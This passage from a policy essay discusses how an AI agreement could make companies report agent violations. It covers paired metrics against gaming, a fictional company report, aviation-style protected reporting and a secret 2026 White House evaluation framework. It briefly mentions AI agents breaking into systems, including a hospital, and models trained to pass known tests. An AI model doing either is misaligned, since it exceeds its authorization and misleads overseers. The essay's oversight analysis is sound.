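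Company C has the shortest list of violations, down from six to three. Before praising it, the evaluator would ask how much of its testing moved to a contractor in November. Company F found none of its five violations itself, so its low number is very weak evidence of compliance.

The median repair time fell from 30 days to 12, but that figure leaves out seven cases that were still open. The 14 withheld items include nine unrepaired flaws, and the evaluator would ask the auditor whether the seven open cases are among them. Which two obligations the companies missed matters more than the number, because a late press release and a missing audit each count as one missed obligation.

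A careful reader could conclude from ten minutes with this page that agents became safer per hour of use, that the agreement probably helped, and that the size of its effect depends on what the contractors were doing. That reader would naturally ask for staged violations to be planted in the contractors' work next quarter as well.

### Companies will optimize the figures

Ships that carry ballast water between oceans now need approved equipment to kill the organisms in it. Riviera's *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges* argues that such rules give manufacturers a reason to obtain the certificate, and finds no published evidence that anyone has consistently enforced the discharge standards at sea. A study of 228 ships between 2017 and 2023, described by Marine Link, found that nearly all met the limits for microbes and small organisms, but almost half of the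 samples broke the limit for larger organisms, and results did not improve over that period.

The best protection against manipulation is to publish figures in pairs, so that gaming one shows up in the other. A company that stops looking for violations will report fewer, but it will also catch fewer staged ones. Moving risky work to a contractor improves the main count but worsens the figure for activity outside the agreement. Adding routine hours lowers the overall violation rate but not the rate for risky work. Random inspections make gaming even harder, because the company doesn't know which records inspectors will check.

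These measures would not stop a company willing to falsify its logs. Only employees who know the truth, or outsiders with access to the original records, could catch that. But a company that had to report figures could no longer cheat just by choosing its words carefully. It would have to commit fraud, which would involve more people and give the company more to lose.

Reporting may also be useful to the company that does it. *Transparency for governance* (Mitchell, 2011) distinguishes disclosure, which informs the public about an organization's behavior, from education, which informs the organization about its own. Anthropic learned about its models' first three break-ins only by searching its own records, and the quarterly form would make every signatory do such a search. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) describes research that links better practices to the reports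 governments send to human rights bodies. Reporting may not be the cause, though, since governments that take the trouble to report may be the ones already improving.

### Publication exposes secrets

Companies should be able to keep some information secret. Attackers could use a description of an unrepaired flaw to exploit it. Exact hours of agent use would reveal a good deal about a company's sales to competitors, but the company could instead publish an index, with the baseline quarter set at 100, from which readers could still calculate changes in the rate.

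Secrecy can even help expose violations. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson show that governments often know about other countries' violations but keep quiet, because speaking up would reveal commercial information or how their spies found out. Governments can instead share the evidence in confidence with international organizations that can keep it secret and analyze it. Under an AI agreement, the auditor or a government office could likewise see everything, while the public would see the counts, including the number of withheld items and the reason for each. In the fictional report, readers learn that two trade secrets were withheld, but not what they are.

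Trump's order of 2 June 2026 required officials to write a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not published the document, the testing metrics or a start date. On 4 August a group of companies went to Washington to review the framework, but Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that even then it was unclear whether the text was final.

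Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources. According to Nolan, companies can volunteer a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined either term. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be left out. The company's own staff would reportedly have limited access to a model under review. That would be a step forward, because most agreements ignore models that companies use internally, but unfortunately nobody outside can confirm it.

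The White House has not given a clear reason for the secrecy. Forlini suggests that it might be national security or a wish to avoid outside input. The June order allows officials to classify the process for deciding which models the framework covers, and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The security argument is reasonable, because if officials published the exact tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and foreign governments would learn which kinds of attack the United States considers feasible.

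Critics from different camps objected. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and argued that a country can't regulate such important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, complained that a rulebook only tech companies can read "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute feared a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors. Small and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer models with government approval, which their own may have no way to get. In September a coalition from left and right called for the rules to be published (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

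The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). It soon received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

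The exam argument justifies keeping only the tests secret. The government could still publish the definition of a covered model, the number of models submitted each quarter, and the number that a company delayed or changed because of the review. Without those numbers the framework's effect will be very hard to judge, because officials were already reviewing models before it existed, and a framework that only wrote this practice down would have changed little. In June they used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market until the company had strengthened their security, and they worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6.

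### Reporting punishes the candid

In the fictional report, company E has the most violations, 15, and it found 13 of them itself. A newspaper that ranked the companies by total violations would put E last and C and F first, which is nearly the reverse of what the evidence supports. If E's customers read that ranking, E will have a reason to search less for violations.

Aviation had this problem fifty years ago. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, then set up a reporting program. Pilots were reluctant to report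 their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works this way. A pilot, controller or mechanic who breaks a rule can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes the names and publishes what others can learn from the case. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation but generally imposes no fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

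An AI agreement could copy several of these features. Reports would go to a body without power to punish, and a signatory that promptly reported its own violation would face no penalty under the agreement. This protection would not cover violations that were deliberate or seriously harmed outsiders. Protecting the employees who file the reports may matter more than protecting the companies, since those employees are often the only people who know about a violation.

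Anonymous reporting would work less well for AI companies than for pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without a name could have come from almost any of them. With only six companies, a report that an agent broke into a hospital through a particular coding tool would identify the maker. Companies would need protection from penalties more than anonymity, and they would still have to face their customers and the press.

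Protected reports are also a poor source of statistics. NASA warns that its reports can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to send them, and a rise may mean only that more pilots have heard of the program. Aviation accident rates come from a separate system in which airlines must notify investigators of every accident. An AI agreement needs the same division. Protected reports would collect near misses and lessons, while the quarterly figures would come from logs and auditors and include every serious violation, whether or not the company had reported it.

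Publishing the share of each company's violations that the company found itself would directly help candid companies and give credit to those that search hard. By that measure, E scores 87% and F scores zero.
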